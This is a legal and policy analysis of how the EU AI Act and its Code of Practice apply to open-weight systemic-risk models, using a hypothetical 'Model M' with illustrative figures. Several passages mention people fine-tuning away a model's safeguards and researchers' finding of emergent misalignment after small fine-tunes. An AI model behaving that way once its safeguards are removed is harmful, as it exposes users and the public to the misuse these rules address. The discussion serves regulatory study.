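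Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, and Zacherl was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted it. Arab 48 names OpenAI, Google and Mistral among the signatories.

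Signing the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance but doesn't prove it. A provider that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the same legal duties, for instance by comparing its measures with those in the Code. The European Commission warns in its guidelines that such a provider may receive more requests for information.

The table covers the Article 55 duties and the documentation duty in Article 53, from which a systemic-risk model is never exempt.

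| Duty | What the provider can still do | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Record how it built and tested the model, and keep the record up to date | Knowledge of how other companies use the model, unless they tell it |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | Test its own copy with current methods, including without refusals | Very little, though it cannot test every modified version |
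| Risk assessment | Study public evidence of misuse, new tools and new defences | The requests that people send to their own copies |
| Risk mitigation | Control its own service, publish a safer version, warn users | The power to correct, filter or switch off other people's copies |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | Follow the news, run a reporting channel, pass on what it learns | A direct view of the prompts and answers that led to the harm |
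| Cybersecurity | Protect its servers and any unpublished versions | Any reason to guard weights that everyone can download |

### Records and tests

Publishing a model's weights hardly affects the provider's documentation duties, because the provider still knows how it trained the model. Measure 10.1 of the Code requires a signatory to keep a detailed description of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after it places the model on the market. The signatory must also describe how the model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware", and the provider of an open model may know little about the systems that others build with it.

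The provider can also keep testing the model, since it still has the weights. The Code requires evaluators to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model, by fine-tuning it and giving it suitable tools. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough testing time for most risks and methods. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is an accepted way of giving access, so an open provider may already have met half of this requirement. If it has an unpublished version that doesn't refuse requests, it must arrange access to that version separately.

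The expense comes from keeping up with the state of the art. In 2032, the provider of the hypothetical open-weight Model M would have to evaluate an old model with that year's methods. The Code eases this requirement slightly by letting signatories rely on earlier assessments that are still appropriate to the risk.

### Mitigation after the weights are out

Measure 5.1 lists examples of safeguards, and publication rules out many of them. The provider can't clean the training data of a finished model. It can filter requests on its own service but not on anyone else's. Vetting users or holding the weights back at first works only before release. Afterwards, the provider can offer tools that help others reduce the risk, such as a filter for hosting companies to run beside the model. It can also publish a safer version, though people may not adopt it.

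A signatory therefore has to do most of this work before it releases the model. Its safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning for the way it plans to release it. Measure 4.1 adds a safety margin for later improvements in the model's capabilities and for people who bypass the safeguards.

M's provider never went through that stage. It had no obligations under Article 55 when it published the weights, because the Commission designated M only afterwards. The Code's deadlines don't fit this case. A signatory must complete its general safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and it must write a report on the model before market release. M's provider had no duty to notify, and M is already on the market. The Commission would presumably have to give the provider a reasonable time to comply.

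The provider might also conclude in a later assessment that M's risk has become unacceptable. Under Measure 4.2, it must then restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. The provider of a hosted model can always make the risk acceptable, if only by switching the model off. But a recall would not reach every copy of M, so its risk could still be unacceptable at the second assessment.

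The Code has no procedure for a provider that no longer controls its model. The Commission's guidelines call for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate", and M's provider could argue that it has no effective measure left. That argument would not excuse it from doing what it still can, such as warning the people who run M.

### Incidents that the provider reads about in the news

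A provider can report a serious incident only if it finds out about it. The Code therefore requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users, modifiers and others to report incidents to them or to the authorities.

The deadline for the first report depends on the harm. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The time runs from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement.

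Suppose criminals use a downloaded copy of M to wreck a power station on 1 March 2028, and the police announce on 20 April that M was involved. If the provider reads the announcement that day, its first report is due by 22 April. In that report, the provider can describe the damage and identify the model. Later it must add an analysis of the cause, including the prompts and M's answers, which it will have only if the police share them. The Code allows for this by requiring information only to the best of the signatory's knowledge.

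The rules on follow-up reports are more awkward. Until the provider has resolved an incident, it must update its report at least every four weeks. It resolves an incident by adopting corrective measures that repair the harm, where possible, and that assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. If the provider can't reduce the risk from copies of M, the rules, read literally, could require it to keep reporting forever. The AI Office would do better to accept a public warning and a detection tool as sufficient to resolve the incident, but the text is unclear on this.

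### When the security duties end

Under Commitment 6 of Zacherl's text, signatories maintain their security measures until the model's weights are publicly available for download or the signatories have securely deleted them. The measures are meant to prevent theft and unauthorised release, so they have no purpose once anyone can download the weights. The wording doesn't specify who makes the weights public, so if a thief posted a closed model's weights online, its provider could arguably stop protecting them too.

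A model is also exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This mainly helps closed providers. A thief would gain little from stealing a model weaker than one available for free, so a single strong open release can exempt several closed competitors from these security measures. The exemption depends on overall capability, but a weaker model could still be better at virology, and the Code has no guidance on how to treat such a model.

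The chapter's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so, read literally, the open model in the comparison must have systemic-risk status too. If M lost that status, a closed provider that had relied on M for its exemption would need another open model for the comparison, even though people could download M as easily as before. That can hardly be the intention, and the Code's recitals favour interpreting the commitments by their purpose.

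M's provider may still have unpublished versions of M to protect. If it trains an especially dangerous version for testing, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, a thief could use that version without repeating the training. The glossary allows "model" to mean a particular version where the context requires it, so the security measures arguably still apply to unpublished versions.

All these exemptions come from the Code, not Article 55. However, the recital on cybersecurity, which the Commission quotes in its guidelines, calls for protection throughout the model's lifecycle only "if appropriate".

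### Whether the lifecycle of public weights ever ends

Under paragraphs 22 to 24 of the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle includes the provider's own work on the model, from the large pre-training run onwards, and the model's "market availability, and use". The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously throughout the lifecycle, combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has likewise defended the Act by saying that its rules cover the lifecycle of models, according to Arab 48.

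Unlike a hosted model, which its provider can switch off, a published model stays in use until the last person stops running it, and nobody will know when that happens. The guidelines do not address this case. On their wording, the lifecycle of a popular open model has no identifiable end date.

The Code sets an earlier end for post-market monitoring, which a signatory must carry out only until the "retirement of the model from being made available on the market". M's provider could try to retire M by deleting the official download page. But hosting companies might still sell access to M in the EU, and the definition does not specify whether their supply counts. Counting it would be hard on the provider, whose duty would then depend on companies it can't control. But if the duty lapsed, the provider would stop monitoring a model that many people still used. Incident reporting has no such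 end point, because Commitment 9 applies throughout the model's lifecycle.

Until then, a provider can monitor an open model reasonably well without seeing anyone's prompts. Measure 3.5 suggests collecting feedback, paying people who find faults, supporting outside research, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. A provider that also runs its own service must monitor that too. The service gives it a sample of real use, though people who want to hide what they are doing will probably prefer a downloaded copy.

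Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update its report on the model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risk acceptable. Examples include access to new tools, a serious incident with a similar model, and better methods of evaluation. The provider may therefore have to update the report even if it hasn't changed the weights for years, and it must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of completing it.

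A provider has to make routine updates every six months only for its most capable models, and not if a model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools are unchanged. An ageing open model would usually stop needing these updates once its provider released a more capable one.

The Act has only two groups of models, but the Code also eases some duties within the stricter group for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result, unless it came onto the market before the Code. M would have to score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and no known difference between them, including in safeguards, could materially increase the risk. M would therefore struggle to qualify by comparison with a closed model, whose users can't remove its safeguards.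 If M did qualify for every risk, its provider would not need outside evaluators, routine six-monthly reports or public summaries.

The Article 55 duties end when the model loses systemic-risk status, even if people go on using it. The provider of a popular open model has no other clear end date for these duties.

### Requests, evaluations and fines

Under Article 91, the Commission can still request documents and other information about compliance from a provider that has published its model's weights. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for wrong or incomplete answers.

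Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first round of requests from the viewpoint of a lawyer who represents model providers. It dates the round to 24 August 2026, five days earlier than Mondaq does, and reports that systemic-risk providers received additional questions about Article 55. An open-weight provider can answer most such questions because it knows which tests it ran, which incidents it has heard of and how it looked for them. If it has no way to stop a certain misuse, it can say so, and the Commission can learn from that answer too.

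Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either because the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Office needs the provider to give it access to a closed model, but it can download an open-weight one. The provider's help still matters for unpublished versions and for facts about the training that outsiders can't recover from the weights.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover, while a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

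Mondaq adds that the breach must be intentional or negligent. A provider isn't negligent merely because a stranger misused a copy it couldn't control, but it may well be if it set up an incident channel and never read the messages. The Commission can also lower a fine if the provider complied with the Code.

Some information reaches the AI Office without the provider's help. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider under Article 89, and Mätzler reports that the Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

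### Providers that are abroad, insolvent or no longer interested

The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who may be the Commission's first formal contact with the company. Under Article 54, the representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model went on the market and answers the AI Office's requests.

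A foreign provider could ignore these obligations. If the provider had no assets in the EU, the Commission would struggle to collect a fine. Its main leverage would be the provider's wish to do business in Europe, which would be weak against a company that gives away its weights and earns nothing there.

Insolvency is harder, because the Commission's guidelines don't discuss it. While the insolvent company exists, its administrator would presumably have to answer requests, and any fine would compete with the claims of other creditors. After the company's dissolution, no one may be left to perform the duties, even if M still has its status on paper. Somebody who bought the business and offered M under their own name might take over as provider, but somebody who bought only the office furniture and servers would not. (These are inferences from the Act's definition of a provider and from how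 insolvency usually works.)

The AI Office can prepare for this by collecting the documents early. A signatory of the Code must give the Office access to the report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The Office can also request the technical documentation while the provider still has staff who can explain it.

The case is simpler when a provider has merely lost interest in its model. Ending support doesn't end the model's systemic-risk status, and the company still exists, still owes the duties and can still pay a fine. If M's provider wants to stop performing those duties, it has a good reason to request a reassessment under Article 52(5) once six months have passed.

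### What would change if Model M lost its designation

Suppose the Commission ends M's designation on 1 December 2028. M's training compute is still below 10^25 FLOP, and its capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models.

| Matter | While the Commission designates M | After the designation ends |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 duties | The provider owes all of them | The provider owes none of them |
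| Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on M | Compulsory | Compulsory only if M fails the open-source conditions |
| EU representative of a foreign provider | Compulsory | Compulsory only if M fails the open-source conditions |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| The Commission's public list | M belongs on it | M comes off it |
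| Information requests | They can cover ordinary and extra duties | They can cover the remaining ordinary duties |
| Copies that people hold | People can run and modify them under the licence | The same |

The Code's Safety and Security chapter would no longer concern the provider, since the European Commission lists it among the documents relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models. The provider could keep some of the commitments voluntarily. For instance, it might leave its channel for reporting incidents open, because that costs little and a report could reveal a serious fault.

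The documentation exemptions would return only if M met the open-source conditions. A licence that allowed only research use, or that required a separate agreement above a certain number of users, would not meet them. But the European Commission accepts licences with narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety, security or fundamental rights. The provider may also sell optional support, as long as people can use M freely without buying it.

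Article 52(5) doesn't specify when the duties stop. When the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the duties end once the provider learns of the decision, and the same rule would make sense here. The Commission could probably still fine the provider for breaches before that date, because ending a designation for the future does not excuse earlier conduct. A careful provider would keep its records in case the Commission fines it for such breaches or designates M again.

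M would also come off the list that Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish. A hospital's buyers might think this means M has become safe, when other models may only have overtaken it. The Commission could prevent that misunderstanding by publishing its reasons for removing M.

For somebody with a copy on their own computer, M would work on 2 December exactly as it did on 30 November. The decision would not touch the weights, the licence or the harm M can do. Companies that build products on M could lose something, however. While the documentation duty applies, a provider that has signed the Code must normally answer their requests for necessary information within 14 days. If the exemption returned, they would have to make do with what the provider had published. (People who modify M raise separate questions.)

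### A source of information or a pointless burden

Whether it is worth keeping M's provider under these duties depends on what regulators expect the duties to achieve. If the aim is to control the copies, the duties are largely pointless, because the provider would pay for tests, reports and staff without changing what a criminal could do with a copy of M. The cost would be hardest on a small company, although the Code lets smaller firms write less detailed reports. A permanent burden could also discourage providers from publishing weights, which some people would welcome. But M's provider has already published, so no later duty can affect that choice.

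The duties look more useful if the aim is to learn about the danger and hold someone accountable for it. The provider knows what M was trained on and which tests M failed. It can recognise M's part in an incident sooner than police who are unfamiliar with the model, and it can tell hosting companies what to watch for. The Code also requires it to decide who in the company is responsible for managing the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, all of which remain possible after the weights are published.

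There is little evidence on how much these benefits are worth in practice. The first formal requests date only from August 2026, and there appear to be no published figures on what the duties cost an open-weight provider or what the AI Office has learned from such a provider.

The Code's chairs and vice-chairs give a reason not to keep old models under these duties indefinitely. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, they say they wrote the Safety and Security chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, and they want the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the capability frontier. They also call for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. If no open model ever left the category, the number of old files to read would grow every year, leaving those staff less time for new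 models.

The provider's information is also most useful in the first months, when few outsiders have studied the model and defenders are still learning what it can do. Ten years later, any competent laboratory can test M as thoroughly as its provider can. The provider's main remaining advantage is its records, which it can hand over once. The case for continuing the duties is therefore strong for a recent open model and weakens as the model ages, even if the copies remain dangerous.

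## Who answers for modified versions

When somebody downloads a published model, trains it further and releases the result, the original provider does not control the new version. The AI Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the provider of that version and takes on a provider's duties. Article 25 treats some modifiers as providers, but it covers only high-risk AI systems.

Recital 109 of the AI Act limits a provider's duties to the modification when somebody modifies or fine-tunes a model. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, read this limit as applying to modifiers as well as original providers, because an original provider often won't know that anyone has changed its model. They accept that the opposite reading remains possible until the Court of Justice rules. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from recital 97, under which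 fine-tuning can produce a new model, and from the Act's definition of a provider.

### The one-third test

Under paragraphs 60 to 71 of the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The modifier must also place the new version on the EU market, so a criminal who alters a model for private use is not a provider.

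Model M, the hypothetical open-weight model that the Commission designated, took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the threshold for its modifiers is 2 × 10^24. The guidelines give an approximation for some large language models that shows how much training this is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the compute, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. If M has 100 billion parameters and its provider trained it on 10 trillion tokens, *C* is 6 × 10^24. Somebody who retrained all of M's parameters would need about 3.3 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

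If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold depends on whether the original model is a systemic-risk model. It is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if so, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if not.

The Commission made the threshold relative to treat modifiers equally whatever the size of the model they start from, because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same amount of text. It also expects a modification that meets the threshold to use a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and to change the systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. It concedes that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

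The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) had earlier proposed a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP for modifying any systemic-risk model. The final test is stricter for M's modifiers but more lenient for those who start from a larger model. For example, if the original was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is now 10^25 FLOP.

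### Small modifications that change the risk

Suppose somebody fine-tunes M with 10^21 FLOP, enough for about 1.7 billion tokens, and removes all its safeguards. This compute is 1/2,000 of the threshold, so under the one-third test this person has no provider duties and need not tell anyone what the new version can do.

M's provider has some responsibility for such versions while M has systemic-risk status. The Commission argues that an original provider cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the provider should allow for smaller ones in its own risk assessment. But the provider only has to do this in general terms, and nobody has to assess the particular version that appears online.

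It is less clear whether the Commission could go below the one-third threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes a case-by-case assessment in which exceeding the threshold generally creates a presumption. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports the threshold as a firm limit. The word "indicative" and the general condition, which doesn't mention compute, both favour the law firm's reading.

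Even so, removing safeguards would be an awkward case for an exception, since the Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies models. The Commission would have a stronger case against a small fine-tune that gave M a dangerous ability it didn't have before.

Hacker and Holweg consider compute inadequate as the only test. They were writing about the 2025 draft, but their objection applies equally to the final version. Even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the organisation is not a provider, nobody has to assess or reduce the risks of the much nastier chatbot that results.

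Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check for major risks that a modification introduces. A modifier could become a provider under either part of the test. They would apply the check even to changes that don't alter the weights. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally pass, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files probably would not. The Article 55 duties would apply only if the added risk were systemic.

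This would catch more of the dangerous cases, but it would require every business that fine-tunes a model to judge the risk. It would do little about an anonymous uploader who removes M's refusals, because such a person is unlikely to do the check or notify the Commission.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

Regulators could also compare how the two models behave. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, studied this option for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They propose scoring both models on several broad abilities and adding up the differences:

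*d* = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|,

where *a* stands for the original's scores and *b* for the modified version's. Suppose M scores 6, 5, 7 and 4 on four abilities and a modified version scores 7, 6, 7 and 6. The distance is 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 4. If the limit were 3, the version would count as a new model however little compute it took. (The scores and the limit are invented.)

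This measure also does not detect the loss of safeguards. A version of M that no longer refused harmful requests but kept its abilities would still score 6, 5, 7 and 4, so the distance would be zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of those tendencies but leave the details to later work.

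They find no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one, so any threshold is partly a policy choice. They also write that a measure such as compute must be tested before anyone can assume it predicts the change in behaviour. They propose fine-tuning several models by different amounts and checking whether the compute used predicts the distance between the scores. The Commission's guidelines cite no such experiment to support the one-third figure.

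The figures are also hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent technical way to verify reported training compute, or to detect developers who use fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

The test does not appear to have been revised in 2026. CADE's undated *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that an AI Office FAQ discusses models that another actor has modified. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) still described general-purpose models as a particular challenge for operators who need to know when a modification triggers new duties.

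### What M's loss of status does to its descendants

A company that uses slightly more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify M and sells the result becomes the provider of the new version. Under paragraph 70, the Commission presumes that a version modified this much has high-impact capabilities if the original "has been classified" as a systemic-risk model. The company must therefore notify the Commission and carry out the Article 55 duties.

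After M loses its designation, the outcome depends on the size of the modification.

| Compute spent on modifying M | While M has systemic-risk status | After M has lost it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | The modifier has no provider duties. M's provider should allow for such changes in its own assessment. | The modifier has no provider duties, and M's provider no longer has to assess systemic risk. |
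| 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | The modifier is a provider, and the Commission presumes systemic risk. | The modifier is a provider, but perhaps with ordinary duties only. The total is 8.1 × 10^24. |
| 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | The modifier is a provider, and the Commission presumes systemic risk. | The same, because the total is 1.01 × 10^25. |

The middle row depends on what "has been classified" means. Read literally, the phrase could cover any model that once had the status, so the presumption would always apply to large modifications of M. The Commission might defend this reading by arguing that M lost its status only because newer models overtook it, and that a large modification could bring it back to their level.

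The better reading is probably that the original model must still have systemic-risk status when the modifier becomes a provider. Paragraph 70 presumes that the new version has high-impact capabilities "as well", which makes little sense if the original no longer has them. Paragraph 64 refers to an original that "is" a systemic-risk model, and a footnote on notification refers to modifying a model "with high-impact capabilities". Paragraph 42 describes a model whose provider has won a rebuttal as "no longer classified", so the Commission accepts that a classification can end. No court or official decision appears to have settled the point.

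On this reading, the date of the modification matters. Suppose one company modifies M with 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 2027 and another does the same in 2029, after M has lost its designation. The first company's version acquired its status through presumed capabilities, so the company, unlike M's provider, cannot request a reassessment. The guidelines also do not provide for the version to lose its status when M does. The 2027 version could therefore remain a systemic-risk model when neither M nor the 2029 version is one. The first company could argue that the presumption ended when M lost its status.

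If M's training compute is unknown and cannot be estimated, the fallback threshold drops from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP when M loses systemic-risk status. Another odd effect is that a modifier can then become an ordinary provider with a hundredth of the compute.

Hacker and Holweg would object to M losing its status. They want courts to measure the "most advanced" models against a fairly stable level, because a model doesn't become safer when a newer one appears. If courts agreed, M would seldom lose its status merely by ageing, and these questions about its descendants would seldom arise. The Commission takes the opposite view in its guidelines and expects the level to move.

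### Compute that a descendant inherits

Under paragraph 121 of the guidelines, a developer that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them in the new model's cumulative total. The totals in the table therefore include M's own training. A descendant of M starts at 6 × 10^24 FLOP and reaches the general threshold of 10^25 after another 4 × 10^24.

Suppose Model N took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its provider persuaded the Commission that it did not have high-impact capabilities. Anyone who uses more than 10^25 FLOP to modify N becomes the new version's provider, and that version's total then exceeds 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That total triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities, whatever "has been classified" means. The modifier has to notify the Commission and make its own case, so N's loss of status does little to help the providers of such heavily modified versions.

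N's 3 × 10^25 FLOP also counts toward smaller modifications of it, and would alone put even a trivial fine-tune above the general threshold. The one-third test keeps hobbyists who make such modifications from becoming providers of systemic-risk models.

A developer that distills a model, training a new one to imitate it, need not count the compute that went into the existing model, but must count the compute used to generate training data that it keeps private. A distilled copy of N could therefore have much of N's ability and a compute total far below 10^25. The Commission would have to rely on the copy's actual capabilities or designate it.

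The rules on inherited compute also leave a gap when several companies modify a model in sequence. Suppose that, after M has lost its status, three companies each add 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total rises to 7.5, 9 and then 10.5 × 10^24, which is above the general threshold. Yet no company has added a third of the compute that went into the version it started from, so by the indicative test none of them is a provider. The 2025 consultation draft would have covered the third company if it could reasonably have known the earlier total, because the draft added the original's compute to the modifier's. Hacker and Holweg approved of that rule for this reason, but the final section on modifiers omits it.

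### When the loss of status matters most

If *C* is the original model's compute, a modifier who uses more than *C*/3 becomes a provider. The new version stays outside the general presumption if the modifier uses no more than 10^25 − *C*. Both conditions can be met only if *C* is below 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. For M, they are met when the modifier uses more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP but no more than 4 × 10^24. A modified version in that range may avoid systemic-risk status if M has already lost its own, but not if M still has it.

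In these cases, M's loss of status can matter more for the new version than for M. When M's designation ends, its provider stops performing duties that could not affect the copies anyway. The company making a new version has the only copy of its weights until it releases them, so it could still test the version, add safeguards or decide not to publish it. But if M has lost its status, the company may not have to assess systemic risk before publishing.

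The Commission could designate the new version separately, but it would first have to find out about it. A provider that falls outside the presumption has no duty to notify, so the Commission might learn of the version only after people had downloaded it.

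## Permanent status, ordinary exit or a different set of duties

The rule on when a published model loses systemic-risk status affects the companies that build on the model as well as its provider. Legislators could make the status permanent for any model with public weights, let such a model lose it on the same terms as any other, or replace it with lighter duties designed for a model that nobody controls. No one appears to have argued for any of these rules in detail, so anyone comparing them has to reconstruct most of the arguments from the law and from other writing on open weights.

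### The case for permanent status

One argument for permanent status is that the provider is responsible for the release. It chose to publish the weights knowing it could not take them back, and it gained customers or reputation, while other people bear the remaining danger. EU law already treats some lasting hazards in a similar way. Under the landfill directive of 1999, the operator of a closed landfill must keep monitoring and maintaining it for as long as the authorities require, which depends partly on how long the site could be hazardous.

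A permanent rule would also be simple to apply. Providers would not file repeated requests, the Commission would not have to argue about benchmarks, and no model would lose its status shortly before someone found a new way to misuse it.

The landfill comparison also shows why this position is weak. A landfill operator can repair a leaking cover or pump out contaminated water, but the provider of an open-weight model cannot do anything comparable to other people's copies. Even the landfill operator's duty ends when the authorities no longer require it. Permanent status would outlast that duty, although the provider can do less. It would also contradict Article 52(5) of the AI Act, which makes no exception for published weights.

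### When irreversibility calls for caution

The appeal to irreversibility has a precise form in economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, studying the development of wild land, and Claude Henry, studying investment decisions, separately showed that if a decision-maker facing an irreversible choice expects to learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. A simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out this option value.

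Suppose the provider of Model M, the hypothetical open-weight model, can publish today or wait a year for tests that will show whether M is dangerous. There is a 70% chance that M is safe, in which case publishing today is worth 10 units to society. If M is dangerous, publishing costs society 20 units. The expected value of publishing today is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

That is positive, so publishing looks worthwhile. But a provider that waits will publish only if M is safe. Even if the delay cuts the benefit to 8 units, waiting is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. Now suppose the provider could recall every copy after a year, which would limit the loss to 3 units. Publishing today would then be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1, and waiting would be the mistake. (All these figures are invented.)

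The extra caution therefore belongs before the release. When Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, vetted security partners first examined it in controlled settings, according to Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff. Z.AI then offered broader access and an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Özcan and colleagues recommend a similar staged approach for frontier models that exceed safety thresholds but have clear scientific value. Only credentialed researchers could download them, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to medical data.

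After M's release, that option no longer exists, and keeping the designation does not bring it back. Ending the designation is much less final, because the Commission can designate M again if new evidence appears. The reasoning of Arrow, Fisher and Henry therefore provides no special reason to keep the designation.

### What a lapse could destroy

However, a new designation might not restore everything. Once the duties end, M's provider may close its channel for incident reports, delete test results that no other rule requires it to keep, and move the staff who understood the model to other work. If the company dissolves, nobody may be left to perform the duties that a new designation would impose.

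A rough calculation shows when this matters. Let *S* be the expected saving from ending the duties, *p* the probability that ending them proves a mistake, *L* the yearly loss from missing oversight, *t* the number of years before the Commission corrects the mistake, and *R* the value of what nobody can rebuild. Ending the designation is worthwhile if

*S* > *p* × (*L* × *t* + *R*).

Suppose *S* is €5 million, *p* is 10%, *L* is €10 million and *t* is one year. If *R* is zero, the expected loss is €1 million and the Commission should end the designation. If *R* is €60 million, the expected loss is €7 million and the Commission should keep it.

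*L* and *R* cover only the harm that the provider's work would have prevented. The rest of the harm that people do with M would happen under either decision, so an advocate of permanent status who counts it too will greatly overstate the case.

Reducing *R* in the formula would be a less burdensome remedy. If the AI Office obtains the technical documentation and test results before the designation ends, most of the written information will survive. The knowledge of M's developers is harder to preserve, but permanent status would not preserve it either, since employees leave.

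A mistaken exit could also lead to another irreversible release, because a company that heavily modifies M may then be able to publish the result without assessing systemic risk. The option-value argument therefore applies here even though M has already been released. But it supports requiring the modifier to notify the AI Office before publishing, which would address the danger more directly than keeping M's original provider under Article 55 forever.

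### The case for ordinary exit

The text of the Act supports ordinary exit. If M has fallen far behind the most advanced models, its provider can argue that the reason for the extra duties no longer exists, as would be true of a closed model with the same scores.

Tse and colleagues offer some support for this view. They would match the precautions for a new open release to its position relative to the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier would get the most intensive testing, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals the frontier would go through standardised evaluations, while one well below it would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. They apply this scale at the time of release. But a published model moves down the same scale as it ages, so it would be odd to insist on the strictest treatment indefinitely.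 (Z.AI publishes frontier weights itself and has an interest in lighter rules for them.)

A critic can answer that open-weight and closed models differ after exit. The provider of a closed model still controls it, but once M leaves the category, nobody has to watch for incidents involving its copies. The EU principle of equal treatment forbids treating comparable cases differently, but it also forbids treating different cases identically without an objective justification.

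This answer is sound but limited. M's provider could not control the copies before the exit either, so the exit removes only a source of information. That loss might justify a continuing duty to supply information, but not all of Article 55.

Ordinary exit also keeps the Act's division of models into only two groups. Carey criticises this division for abandoning the proportionality of risk, the central principle of risk-based regulation. M would become less important gradually, but its provider's extra duties would all end on the same day.

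### How providers might respond

The less providers discount future costs, the more permanent status would discourage them from publishing weights. Suppose the duties cost €2 million a year and a company discounts future costs at 5% a year. Ten years of duties would cost €15.4 million in present value, and permanent duties would cost €40 million (€2 million ÷ 0.05).

Whether the status is permanent would matter to a company that expects to exist in 20 years, but hardly to a start-up that expects to sell itself or fail within three, or to a foreign company that does not intend to pay. Permanent status could therefore discourage the providers most likely to perform the duties, while the least reliable ones kept publishing models.

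If legislators want fewer open releases, a strict test before publication would serve them better than a general deterrent, because it would separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Tse and colleagues list benefits that a general deterrent would sacrifice, including research that needs direct access to a model's parameters and private use on a hospital's own computers.

A provider could also stop training just below 10^25 FLOP. Carey gives an estimate of about 25 models above that threshold in 2025 and a count of 63 that had reached 10^24 by December 2024, so many developers already work within reach of it. He adds that a developer may use less compute in training and let the model compute for longer when it answers, which can increase its abilities. The Commission would then have to notice those abilities before it could designate the model. No public evidence shows that a provider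 has limited an open model's training to stay below the threshold, and the price of computing power would explain such a limit equally well.

Easy exit would create a different temptation, which is to abandon a model after release. Suppose two companies publish equivalent models. One keeps training its model to correct faults, runs a hosted service and signs up business users, while the other abandons its model the day after release. The first company's compute and registered users go up, so its model may stay in the category for longer. The abandoned model becomes outdated sooner, and its provider can cite its lack of customers.

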